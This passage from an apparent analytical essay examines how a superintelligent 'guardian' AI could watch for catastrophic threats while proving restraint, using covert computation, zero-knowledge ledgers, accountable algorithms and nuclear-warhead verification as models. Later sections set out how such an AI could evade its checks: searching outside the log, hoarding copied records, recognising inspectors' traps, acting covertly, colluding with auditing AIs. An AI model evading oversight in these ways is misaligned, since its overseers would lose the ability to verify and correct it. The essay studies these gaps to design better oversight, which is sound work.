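Whether the guardian can stay hidden after a favourable result depends on the version of the protocol. In the simpler version, only one side gets the result, and the other never learns whether it had a partner. If the guardian took the side that gets the result, it could check a willing company and remain unknown to it. But this version assumes both sides follow the instructions. A dishonest company could substitute a calculation that would expose the guardian.

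The stronger version withstands this kind of cheating. It is also "fair", meaning that if one side can get the result, the other can too with a similar amount of work. The company would therefore learn from a favourable result that a guardian exists.

The guardian learns almost nothing from an unfavourable result. Suppose two of 1,000 laboratories are dangerous, and *Y* contains only the result "clean". If 600 of the clean laboratories take part, the guardian gets 600 clean results and nothing from the other 400. It can't distinguish the two dangerous laboratories from the 398 clean ones that never took part. It can stop watching the 600, which is a real gain in privacy, but it has to investigate the other 400 in some other way. If *Y* contained only "dangerous" instead, the guardian would find the dangerous laboratories only if they volunteered.

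A laboratory can also feed the computation a false record of its work. The agents avoid this by using signed credentials, and a company's records would similarly need a signature or commitment from someone the guardian trusts.

Each side of a secure computation normally proves in zero knowledge that its messages follow the rules. Von Ahn and colleagues avoid such proofs because they inherently reveal that a computation took place. This supports the original argument to some extent, because the best-known tool for narrow checks is unsuitable for a party that wants to hide its participation.

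Later protocols replace the proofs with a less conspicuous check. In Jarecki's *Efficient Covert Two-Party Computation*, each side locks its next messages so that the other side can read them only if that side's earlier messages followed the rules. To a cheat, the locked messages look like random noise. Jarecki notes that the 2005 protocol kept inputs secret from dishonest participants but didn't guarantee a correct result. His protocol does, takes five rounds of messages when only one side gets the result, and is roughly as efficient as comparable protocols that don't hide who took part.

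Jarecki's protocol relies on a public string of data that both sides trust, which matters when one side is a superintelligence. If the guardian had secretly generated the string, it might be able to recover the company's inputs. Both protocols also assume that a problem related to the discrete logarithm problem is hard to solve. A company with an AI that could solve it might be able to detect a guardian that was taking part.

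### Where the argument gives way

According to the argument about open and hidden guardians, a hidden guardian has to watch broadly because a narrow check needs the watched party's knowing agreement, which the guardian can't ask for without revealing itself.

| Route | What it weakens in the argument | What the guardian still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | The conclusion that a guardian without these methods can't limit what it learns | Bind itself, or avoid reading when a threat looks like ordinary life |
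| Published proofs | The assumption that the guardian has to ask | Choose the question, or check anyone who publishes nothing |
| A front | The claim that asking reveals the guardian, and that the watched party has to agree to the real arrangement | Count on the most suspicious parties, or claim their informed consent |
| Covert computation | The claim that asking reveals the guardian, and that the watched party has to know it has a partner | Involve anyone who doesn't volunteer, or interpret a silence |

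The strong claim, that a hidden guardian can't limit what it learns, is false as it stands. A guardian can limit what information it keeps or uses without anyone's help. It can also limit what it collects wherever a narrow sensor, a published proof, a front or a covert volunteer can settle the question. The claim applies at most to people who publish nothing, distrust inspectors and volunteer for nothing. To find out what they are doing, a hidden guardian would usually have to read their files or enlist a custodian through a front.

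None of the four routes refutes the weak claim that a hidden guardian can't show the public that it limits itself. The DNA company could publish its proof along with the inspectorate's question, and everyone could confirm that the inspectorate had learned only one fact about the orders. But nobody would think to ask what the inspectorate's secret owner had learned by other means.

The guardian could confide in a few people and let them check its work. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service found out in 1993 who owned Crypto AG. Its head and no more than two other employees knew at any one time. They used the knowledge to decode foreign messages, and no defence minister heard about it until 2019. A guardian's confidants might be more scrupulous, but the public couldn't judge their work or even know about it.

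## How a watcher can prove its own restraint

A guardian that people know about can offer them evidence about its own conduct, which makes it the prover and the public the verifier. But it can't publish its files, because that would warn the people it suspects and expose everyone else it has looked at. American courts have the same problem with secret surveillance orders, and a group at MIT has designed a system for those courts.

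### Orders under seal

When US police want someone's emails, they ask a judge for an order and take it to the company that holds them. The company can contest the order or hand over the data. Judges often seal these orders, hiding them from the public for a time, and forbid the company from telling its customer. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, affecting 57,392 accounts. The figures are public only because Google chose to release them.

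Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests, described how judges forget about sealed orders, so that temporary seals become permanent. The target can't appeal against an order she doesn't know about, and the company usually finds it cheaper to comply, so judges get almost no guidance from higher courts. Nobody outside can tell how much surveillance takes place. Smith proposed that each order carry a public cover sheet with details such as the kind of data, the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

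Secrecy also makes fraud easier. In 2016 authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for eavesdropping on a love interest. She allegedly kept it going for about a year by forging judges' signatures.

### The public ledger

Frankle and colleagues developed Smith's cover sheet into a system called AUDIT. It uses a public ledger, a list that participants can add to but nobody can delete from.

1. A judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it, together with the date on which the seal expires.
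2. The police send their request to the company. They post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches a judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the request it received is the one the police committed to.
4. The company hands over the data. It posts a commitment to its reply and a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.
5. Once the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the first commitment. If the judge refuses, everyone can see that.

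Suppose the order concerns an email address *m*. The judge picks a random number *w*₁ and posts the hash H(*m*, *w*₁), then gives the police *w*₁ with the order because they need it for their proof. The police pick *w*₂ and post H(*m*, *w*₂). Their proof shows that both hashes were made from the same address, while the public sees only two meaningless strings. The Brooklyn prosecutor couldn't have produced a proof, because she would have had a forged signature but no matching entry from a judge.

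The proof has to point to the judge's entry, which reveals who approved the request and when. In a quiet district, that might be enough to alert a criminal gang. To avoid this, the police can prove that their request matches one of, say, the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one. A judge can also sign as an unnamed member of a group of courts.

Frankle and colleagues assume that police and companies may cheat but trust the courts to post their orders honestly. A guardian would need someone independent in the judge's role. If the guardian issued its own orders, its proofs would show only that it had followed them.

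The courts can also publish totals without showing one another their figures. There are about 900 federal judges, too many for one joint computation, so each judge splits her count into twelve random shares and sends one to each of twelve regional appeals courts, which do the computing. The counts stay private as long as one of the twelve is honest. The appeals courts can add up orders and also compute, for example, how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times.

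### Running times and adoption

Frankle and colleagues tested the system on a computer with 16 processor cores.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Proving that a request matches an order | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a match with one identified order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Adding up the counts of 300 judges who all compute together | Nearly 8 minutes |
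| Adding up the counts of 1,000 judges through twelve appeals courts | Under 20 seconds |

The last figure excludes the time needed to send the shares, and questions with a cut-off, such as the one about ten orders, took much longer. Even so, the computing is manageable. At two minutes per proof, one such computer could produce proofs for all the requests Google received in 2016 in about 39 days, and a citizen could check all those proofs in under three hours.

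The proofs in this version depend on a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who learned those numbers could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court, each contribute randomness and then destroy it, so that the setup is secure if at least one of them is honest. If the prover is a guardian, the contributors would have to do this where it couldn't watch them, or the system would have to use a newer kind of proof that doesn't need a secret setup.

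The courts don't appear to have adopted the system. In 2018 the team was exploring a prototype with individual federal judges, according to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*, but *AUDIT*, MIT's page about the project, lists only the original paper.

The problem Smith described persists. Police still obtain hundreds of thousands of secret orders and subpoenas a year, and no official statistics exist for the methods they use most, according to a summary of the *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* by Senator Ron Wyden's office. The bill, which Wyden introduced, would make courts publish basic facts about every order, even a sealed one, as his office explains in its section-by-section notes. This requirement is close to Smith's cover sheet and needs no cryptography. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee in February, as the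 U.S. Congress record shows.

### Following a rule that nobody may read

The rules in Frankle and colleagues' system are public, and only the cases are secret. A guardian might want to hide some of its rules too. Suppose it reads a laboratory's files whenever the laboratory buys more than 5,000 AI chips in a year. If it published this threshold, a laboratory with something to hide would stay just below it.

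Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, consider the same problem with tax audits and airport security. They propose that the decision-maker publish three commitments:

- *A*, to the rule,
- *B*, to the facts of the case,
- *C*, to the decision.

A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the rule in *A* to the facts in *B* gives the decision in *C*. If the guardian uses the same *A* for every laboratory, people know that it holds them all to the same rule. If it published *A* before it knew the facts, people also know that it didn't design the rule to catch a particular laboratory.

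The guardian can also prove facts about the rule itself. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lender who proves that an applicant's credit score would be the same if her gender were reversed. A guardian could similarly prove, without revealing the number of chips, that its rule does not depend on the religion of a laboratory's staff.

If the guardian randomly picks which laboratories to inspect, it could repeat the draw until it got the result it wanted. Kroll and colleagues would prevent this by starting the draw from a number that the decision-maker can't control, such as one from public dice rolls.

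None of this shows that the rule is a good one. The decision-maker might also refuse to open a commitment, or destroy the information needed to open it. A court can punish an official for this or assume the worst about what the commitment contained, but people may have no way to punish a guardian.

Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) applies similar tools to classified laws. Officials commit to their records and to the law, and the public can check that the records comply without reading either. The officials can't backdate records and must account for any they delete. The secrecy holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one variant, an agency automatically pays a fee when its hidden records show a violation.

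The paper opens with a passage from Kafka about people whose nobles keep the laws secret. The people are convinced that the nobles apply the laws scrupulously, but still find it "extremely painful" to live under laws they don't know. Goldwasser and Park's system could give such people proof of what they already believe, but the people still wouldn't know how to stay within the law or what to object to.

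Some real law is secret. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications, including those with Americans, without individual warrants. A special court that meets in secret supervises the programme, and on 17 March 2026 it issued a classified opinion on the programme. Officials told the Senate that they expected to release the opinion within 15 days, according to *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026). On 9 June, three days before the law was due to expire, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reported that Senator Ron Wyden was still being stonewalled.

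A rule can also stay secret permanently. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, describe how Goethe tried to find out what his publisher would pay for a poem. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. In Canetti and colleagues' scheme, the seller commits to the price and later proves that the outcome followed from it. No lawyer has to know the price, and nobody ever learns it unless the outcome gives it away. The same method works for far more complicated rules. But the commitment binds only someone without "exceedingly high computational power", so a superintelligence would have to use the larger proofs that are sound regardless of the prover's computing power.

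### Open existence, secret operations

These systems differ in how much they let a watcher hide.

| System | What can stay secret | What people have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | Targets, cases and which judge approved a request | The rules, who has to post, and when each seal expires |
| Kroll and colleagues | The rule, the facts and the decision | Who is applying a rule, and that it was fixed in advance |
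| Goldwasser and Park | The records and the law | Who keeps the records, and whether they pass each audit |
| Canetti and colleagues | The rule, permanently | Any properties that its owner proves, and the outcome |

Cryptographic verification could allow a guardian to be open about its existence while keeping its operations secret. It could hide whom it watches, why, and perhaps even the rule it follows, and still prove that its recorded actions complied with that rule. Criminals would find it harder to evade than a guardian that published everything, and the public would accept it more readily than Tegmark's protector god, which hides its existence.

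A guardian that wanted to prove its restraint couldn't hide that it exists or which activities its proofs cover. If it posted commitments and proofs under a false name, readers would learn only that the owner of some key had followed a rule. They wouldn't know whose conduct the proofs described, so the proofs couldn't reassure them about a guardian they had never heard of. Proofs with enough detail to reassure them would also reveal the guardian's existence.

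Segal and colleagues' Openness Principle requires public procedures, so it forbids secret rules but might allow a guardian to hide its targets. *Seldom* (2024), which describes an anonymity network that can unmask selected users, argues that police should tell the public about targeted surveillance but notes that prompt disclosure helps criminals escape. Keeping the surveillance secret until the investigation ends is a reasonable compromise for a bank robbery. But a guardian that watches for engineered viruses might say that its investigations never end, which would keep its surveillance secret indefinitely.

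### Watching that never reaches the ledger

All these proofs concern what the watcher has recorded. Let *E* be the set of searches that a guardian has actually made, and *L* the set in its log. The proofs show that every search in *L* was lawful. People want to know that every search in *E* was lawful, and for that they also need

*E* ⊆ *L*,

which means that no search is missing from the log. Frankle and colleagues concede that the match between a log and real events "cannot be enforced using technological means alone". Kroll and colleagues make a related point about ordinary computer logs, which are just files that someone can rewrite until they bear no relation to what the computer did. A ledger of commitments prevents later rewriting, but it doesn't force anyone to make an entry in the first place.

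In Frankle and colleagues' system, police and companies check each other. A company can report the police to the judge for sending a request they haven't posted to the ledger, and the police can report a company that fails to post its reply. But if both want to hide a search, they can leave it off the ledger or post false but consistent entries. The only remaining safeguard is that a judge may ask for the ledger entries when the police use the data as evidence in court. Intelligence agencies rarely use their data in court, and a guardian that acted through small nudges might never need to.

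The FBI has run unlogged searches. In April 2024 Congress required its agents to record their reasons for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans, and the Justice Department to audit those searches. That August, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody counted or tracked, according to a summary by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits on the programme. The surveillance court described the practice in a March 2025 opinion, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025) published with redactions that September, thirteen months after the overseers found out.

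The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, takes a milder view based on a report by the government's privacy oversight board. It describes the tool as a drop-down menu that agents used to narrow their queries, and notes that the FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. So the two sides disagree partly about whether using the menu counts as a search. The dispute continues, as the classified opinion of March 2026 also objects to filtering tools, according to press reports cited by The American Prospect (2026).

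A log can therefore be incomplete even if nobody intends to deceive, because someone has to define which acts belong in it. Defining them would be harder for a guardian than for the FBI. An FBI agent who types a name into a search box has clearly made a search, but an AI that reads a million messages to find one plot has in some sense examined every sender, and its designers would have to decide whether to log one entry or a million.

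Official statistics have the same gap. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), from the intelligence director's office, reports an FBI compliance rate of 98.9% among searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed. A zero-knowledge proof could make such a figure impossible to falsify, but the figure would still cover only those searches.

### Checks from outside

Making data unreadable without a log entry could narrow the gap. In Frankle and colleagues' system, the company answers only if it finds a matching commitment on the ledger. A stronger version would encrypt the records and divide the key among several holders who each refuse to help until the log entry appears. Every search of those records would then be logged, unless all the holders collude or the watcher has another way in.

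*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes a way to make secret access even harder. Police who want to unlock a phone would have to track down the owners of other, randomly chosen phones and get their approval. This takes time and money, and strangers hear about each case. Police could do it to investigate a murder, but not to unlock every phone in a city. A superintelligence might have less trouble finding and persuading the owners, but it would still have to tell them about each case.

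Another check would be to let anyone whom the guardian arrests, fines or shuts down demand the log entry behind the action. This would make unlogged watching less useful, since the guardian couldn't openly act on what it found. But the guardian could still use the secret information to decide where to look, then make a logged search and pretend that it had started there.

Inspectors could also set traps by planting fake plots in places the guardian isn't supposed to look and waiting for a reaction. If a guardian that was secretly looking had a 5% chance of giving itself away each time, fifty traps would catch it about 92% of the time. But a superintelligence would probably recognise the traps, and a patient one could never react to anything it wasn't supposed to know.

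Physical limits hold even if the watcher makes no mistakes. Watching requires sensors, cables, storage and computing power, all of which inspectors can look for. Suppose the only cable into the guardian's building carries a million bits a second. Compressed speech takes about 10,000 bits a second, so the guardian could listen to at most a hundred phone calls at once. In a country with a million calls in progress, that is one call in ten thousand. But if software at the other end of the cable turned speech into text, which takes about 120 bits a second, the guardian could follow some 8,000 calls. Inspectors would therefore have to check the computers near the microphones as well as the cable.

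Another check on human agencies is that staff and overseers who see something wrong can report it, as Justice Department officials did with the FBI's filter. A guardian may have no employees. People could ask other AI systems to examine it, but they would then have to know that those systems were neither deceived by the guardian nor colluding with it, which is the recursive oversight problem again.

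### Would the checks bind a superintelligence?

The checks work only if the guardian depends on other people for its information. If phone companies hold the records and independent groups hold the keys, the guardian has to go through them, and their own logs will record its requests. If it can break into the companies' computers, or has its own cameras and satellites, it can collect information without recording it in the ledger and still post valid proofs about the searches it is willing to disclose.

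People would also have to limit what the guardian could reach before they switched it on. If it had free access to readable records for even a week, it could copy them and search the copy for years without asking anyone, and no keys or ledgers set up later would reveal this. People would have to keep the ledger's commitments somewhere the guardian couldn't alter them. Kroll and colleagues suggest printing commitments in a newspaper, which would leave copies in thousands of homes and libraries.

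A guardian could willingly accept such limits to earn people's trust. But the limits would have to hold even if it changed its mind, or people would again be relying on its word. So for its log to be trustworthy, the guardian would have to give up any means of observation that people couldn't inspect, and it would miss some dangers that a freer guardian would catch.

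## Refusal, false declarations and undeclared activity

A guardian that used only means of observation that people could inspect would depend heavily on what others told it. Most companies might gladly prove that they had screened their orders or kept within a limit on computing power, because a proof would spare them a search. The people a guardian most needs to catch would lie, refuse to answer or stay off its list. Arms inspectors have the same problem, and researchers have designed a zero-knowledge proof for them that works on physical objects.

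### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to know that each object entering the dismantling plant is a real warhead, but the host can't let them learn its design. The usual proposal is a machine that measures the warhead and shows only a green or a red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* why both sides find such a machine hard to trust. The host has to be sure that the machine doesn't leak its measurements, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it, since the host probably keeps it between visits.

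The two sides also have to agree on what to measure. Between 1996 and 2002, a joint project of Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency tested only whether an object contained a minimum mass of plutonium with isotopes within certain limits. With a test like this, the host knows exactly what a fake must contain to pass. Comparing the whole object with a genuine warhead is harder to fool but involves more secret data.

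Glaser and colleagues avoid recording the secret data at all, an idea they illustrate with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts. If the totals are equal, the bags very probably held the same number. Bob can't work out that number, because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

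In computer simulations, this kind of comparison revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a test object. The later journal paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), also relied on calculations.

### Detectors that start partly full

A real inspection uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead, dense parts stop more of them, and detectors behind it record a kind of shadow picture, which would reveal the design. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a version in which the picture of a true warhead comes out blank (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016).

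Each of their detectors is a glass tube of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays there until someone counts it, so the detector needs no electronics that either side could tamper with. Before the inspection, the host privately loads each tube with some bubbles. If *N* is the total that both sides have agreed on, and the genuine warhead would produce *g* bubbles at a certain position, the host loads *N* − *g*. The inspected object then adds its own number, *b*, and the inspector counts

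(*N* − *g*) + *b*.

Suppose *N* is 1,200 and the genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles at one position, so the host loads 500. A genuine warhead adds about 700 and brings the count to 1,200. A fake with less metal there might add 900, and the inspector would count 1,400.

For a genuine warhead, every tube therefore shows 1,200 bubbles, plus or minus random noise. The inspector could have written down such numbers herself before the inspection, so she learns only that the objects match. For a fake, the picture shows where it differs from the genuine warhead, which may reveal something about the design. The secrecy protects only an honest host, and Philippe and colleagues think this could deter cheating.

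A dishonest host could load the tubes to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares a set of tubes for every object, including the genuine one, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. With one genuine warhead and one fake, a host that had prepared a matching set for each would escape half the time. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. With nine fakes and one genuine warhead, and a test that misses one mismatch in ten, the host's chance of escaping a single round is

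1/10 + 9/10 · 1/10 = 19%.

### Results with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors. They scored each object by adding up the squared differences between the detector readings and the agreed total, scaled for the expected noise. A true object should score about 7 on average.

| Object presented | Score | Chance that a true object would score this high |
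|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | 133 and 88 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last fake would fail a test that rejects any result a true warhead would produce less than 5% of the time, but that test would also reject one true warhead in twenty. The fake would pass if the threshold were 1%. More bubbles or repeated tests would better distinguish the fake from a true warhead.

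The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. Two objects can also cast similar shadows even if they contain different isotopes, and only some isotopes are suitable for a bomb. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) addresses this problem using a different physical effect, in which each kind of atomic nucleus absorbs and re-emits gamma rays at its own set of energies.

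### Where the genuine warhead comes from

All these comparisons need at least one object that the inspectors already believe to be a real warhead. If the host supplies a dud as the reference, a hundred identical duds will match it, and the comparison can't expose the deception because it shows only that the objects are alike.

Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors choose a warhead from a missile in active service. A country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with duds in case an inspector picks one. The inspectors then have to keep the warhead in sight from the missile to the test room. The mathematics therefore depends on guards, seals and an assumption about how countries behave.

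A guardian would need a similar starting point for every proof it received. Otherwise, a DNA company could run the agreed program correctly on an invented order book and wouldn't need to forge an attestation report.

### Warheads that nobody declared

Philippe and colleagues' protocol begins with the host declaring which objects the treaty covers. Even if every declared warhead passes, the host may have another hundred in a tunnel. Let *D* be the set of declared warheads and *W* the set of all the warheads that exist. The inspection is evidence about *D*, and inspectors who want to draw conclusions about *W* also need to know that

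*W* ⊆ *D*.

A guardian's log of its own searches has the same gap.

US and Russian negotiators reduced the problem by limiting deployed strategic weapons. As Glaser and colleagues note, these belong to silos, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. Warheads in storage and small tactical weapons have no such large, distinctive carrier. A guardian might likewise find it easy to count data centres that draw as much power as a town, but hard to count DNA synthesisers in spare rooms.

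### When silence is bad news

A company that refuses to take part might seem easier to deal with, because the guardian at least knows about it. Economists have a well-known argument that such a refusal reveals that the company has something to hide.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box can hold from zero to a hundred apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says that there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to reveal the true number.

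CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains how disclosure spreads among many sellers. The firm with the best news reveals it, so buyers think less of all the silent firms. The best of those then has a reason to disclose too, and this repeats until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can hide data but not falsify it. His customers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything he hides is very unfavourable.

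Zero-knowledge proofs seem to strengthen this argument. A company could once say that it kept quiet to protect its customers or trade secrets. It loses that excuse if it can prove that its orders are clean without revealing any of them.

But the result holds only if disclosure costs almost nothing, the claims can be checked, and the audience knows that the silent party has the information and reasons as the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the last condition with a simple game in which one player could reveal or withhold a fact. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A superintelligent guardian probably wouldn't make that mistake, but it might be too suspicious if it assumed that every silent company was as calculating as Grossman's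 seller.

### Refusal as a confession

According to an argument from 2026 that extends the economists' result, refusing a check amounts to a confession if the check demonstrably reveals nothing that the institution has a legitimate reason to keep secret. One of the examples given is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which didn't adopt a method of proving that it held its customers' money. When FTX collapsed in 2022, it turned out to have spent billions of dollars of that money.

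The author applies this argument only to "machines", which include governments and companies as well as AI systems, arguing that machines have no right to privacy. The author wants people to be able to check machines, including a government's surveillance system, and explicitly isn't defending machines that monitor people. The argument would therefore apply to a large AI company, and to a guardian that refused a harmless check on its own conduct, but not to someone who won't let the guardian examine her phone. A guardian's list of sites would include hard cases between these, such as a laboratory that one person runs at home.

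It is also hard to show that the check is harmless. The secrecy of the warhead test rests on the assumption that inspectors only count bubbles. If they could measure the radioactivity the beam leaves in the detectors, they might recover the pattern the host loaded. Errors in the host's measurements could also leak information if inspectors test many warheads against the same reference picture. An honest host might refuse because its experts hadn't ruled out such leaks, or because it expected the other side to find one later.

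Cost is another innocent reason. Suppose that proving costs a clean site *c*, a visit from inspectors costs it *K*, and the guardian inspects a share *q* of the sites that refuse and a share *a* of those that supply proofs. The site saves money by supplying a proof only if

*c* < (*q* − *a*) · *K*.

Suppose the guardian inspects every site that refuses to supply a proof and one in a hundred of those that supply one, and each visit costs the site $50,000 in lost work. Supplying a proof then saves the site money, on average, if the proof costs less than $49,500. A proof about an order book might cost far less than that. But a proof about an AI model takes far more computing than the work it covers, so a small laboratory with nothing to hide might prefer to let the inspectors in.

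A company may also keep quiet because it can't predict how the audience will use its answer. This is the exception in the title of the CLS Blue Sky Blog's piece. For example, a clinic might be willing to prove that it makes no viruses but worry that it will be asked about abortions next.

### What pressure does to the honest and the guilty

Treating refusal as guilt can lead guilty parties to lie instead. *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (Seidmann and Stein, 2000) makes this argument about criminal suspects. It argues that guilty suspects who can't safely stay silent will tell false stories, and that juries, knowing this, will give less weight to any story without supporting evidence, including true ones told by innocent people. The paper is answering Jeremy Bentham's objection that the right to silence helps only the guilty, because an innocent person almost always wants to explain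 himself.

Bibas objects that about 80 to 90% of suspects talk to the police anyway, which suggests that most don't use silence as the theory predicts. But the theory may fit a guardian's targets better than ordinary suspects, because a group planning a secret weapon has time to work out which answer is safest. If refusal were always punished, such a group would supply a valid proof about false records. An honest laboratory with old equipment that can't sign its records would then find it harder to convince anyone that those records were real.

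A site that supplies a proof to avoid a search may not be consenting freely. This matters less if the guardian already had legitimate authority to search every site, because the chance to supply a proof instead gives each site a better option than it had before. Without that authority, the search is a penalty for refusing, and a high rate of participation is poor evidence that people approve.

### Can a court order someone to prove something?

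A guardian could also order people to produce proofs. American courts have faced a related question, which is whether the police can force the owner of an encrypted phone to unlock it. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves, and unlocking a phone can imply testimony, such as "I know the password". Since 1976 the government has been able to compel an act if it already knows what the act would imply.

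*Protecting Cryptography Against Compelled Self-Incrimination* (Scheffler and Varia, 2021) uses cryptography to define what the government already knows. *How a cryptographic definition of “knowledge” can help us understand the Fifth* (Scheffler, 2021) gives the example of a plane ticket. If a friend has told the police that the ticket is in your desk drawer, the police could fetch it themselves, so they may order you to bring it. They can't demand documents they don't know exist. By this standard the government often can't compel decryption, and a guardian bound by it would have trouble ordering proofs of facts it didn't already have good evidence for.

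Scheffler and Varia also find that secure multiparty computation is particularly vulnerable to compelled disclosure, and they design versions that resist it. This weakness matters for narrow searches of phone records because they protect bystanders only if some keyholder can refuse to help, and a keyholder under a court order may be unable to refuse.

*Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (Cohen, Scheffler and Varia, 2022), which the two authors later wrote with a colleague, proposes a framework more favourable to the government. The government must specify a test, such as getting past the login screen, and show that the person can pass it. The person may then pass it by any means. Under this approach, the government could generally compel someone to enter a password or open a commitment. But some encryption has a second password that reveals a harmless set of files, and the owner could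 use that one unless the government had evidence of particular files to check for.

The framework treats *making* a commitment differently from opening an existing one, which the government can compel. When the government orders someone to make a commitment, it can't specify a test that ensures it gets what it wants. A company ordered to commit to its true order book could commit to a false one, and nobody could tell by looking at the commitment.

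Courts disagree about compelled decryption. Cohen and colleagues report that judges can make people enter a password in Massachusetts but not in Indiana, and can demand the password itself in New Jersey. The essay *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* argues that the Fifth Amendment is no obstacle if the government independently knows that the suspect knows the password. The privilege protects people, not companies, so in the United States most of the sites on a guardian's list couldn't rely on it.

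### A million sites

Some invented figures illustrate how much surveillance an open guardian could give up. Suppose it knows of 1,000,000 sites that could make something dangerous. It asks each for a proof, and 95% supply one. It audits 1% of those sites in person and inspects every site that refuses.

| Group | Sites | Sites examined closely |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied a proof and escaped an audit | 940,500 | 0 |
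| Supplied a proof and faced an audit | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Refused | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 59,500 |

The guardian examines about 6% of the sites and leaves the files of the other 94% unread. This greatly improves privacy for the people who work at those 940,500 sites.

The gain in safety depends on what the dangerous sites do. If there were ten and all of them refused, inspectors would find them among the 50,000 refusers. A refuser would be twenty times as likely to be dangerous as the average site, but the chance would still be only one in 5,000, so treating refusal as proof of guilt would condemn 4,999 innocent sites for every guilty one.

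But the ten have no reason to refuse. A refusal always leads to an inspection, while a proof based on false records leads to one only 1% of the time. If all ten lie, there is about a 90% chance that the audits miss every one of them. The 50,000 inspections of refusers then find none of the ten, although they give honest sites a reason to supply proofs.

To give each liar a 50% chance of an inspection by audits alone, the guardian would have to audit 475,000 sites, which would undo much of the gain in privacy. Better evidence about the records is a more efficient remedy. If customers' signatures, counters inside the machines and suppliers' invoices exposed half of all false declarations, each liar would face a 50.5% chance of discovery with the original 9,500 audits. The guardian would need help from customers and suppliers, but it wouldn't have to read anyone's files.

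### One site that isn't on the list

An eleventh dangerous site that the guardian doesn't know about would never receive a request, so the guardian would get neither a proof nor a refusal. The site also wouldn't be on the list from which the auditors draw their sample. Its chance of discovery would be zero, even if every proof were sound and the guardian audited all 1,000,000 declared sites.

To find the site, the guardian needs information that covers places nobody has declared. It could compare the declared sites with lists kept by others, such as the customer lists of firms that make DNA synthesisers or AI chips. A variation on private set intersection could reveal only the buyers missing from the declarations. This would require the makers' cooperation but not the buyers'. Sensors could also detect unusual heat or power use without recording anything else.

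Such monitoring has to cover everyone, even if it collects very little about each person. It also produces false alarms. If sensors covered ten million undeclared buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to make 10,000 more visits, all to people the guardian had never asked for a proof.

The minimum the guardian would need to collect depends on the threat. Training a powerful AI currently takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so sales records and power meters might be enough to find an undeclared data centre. Someone who bought a second-hand synthesiser for cash and works in a spare room may not appear on any list, and the machine's heat would look like an oven's. To find that person reliably, the guardian would have to watch inside homes. If people forbade this, they would have to accept that it might miss someone.
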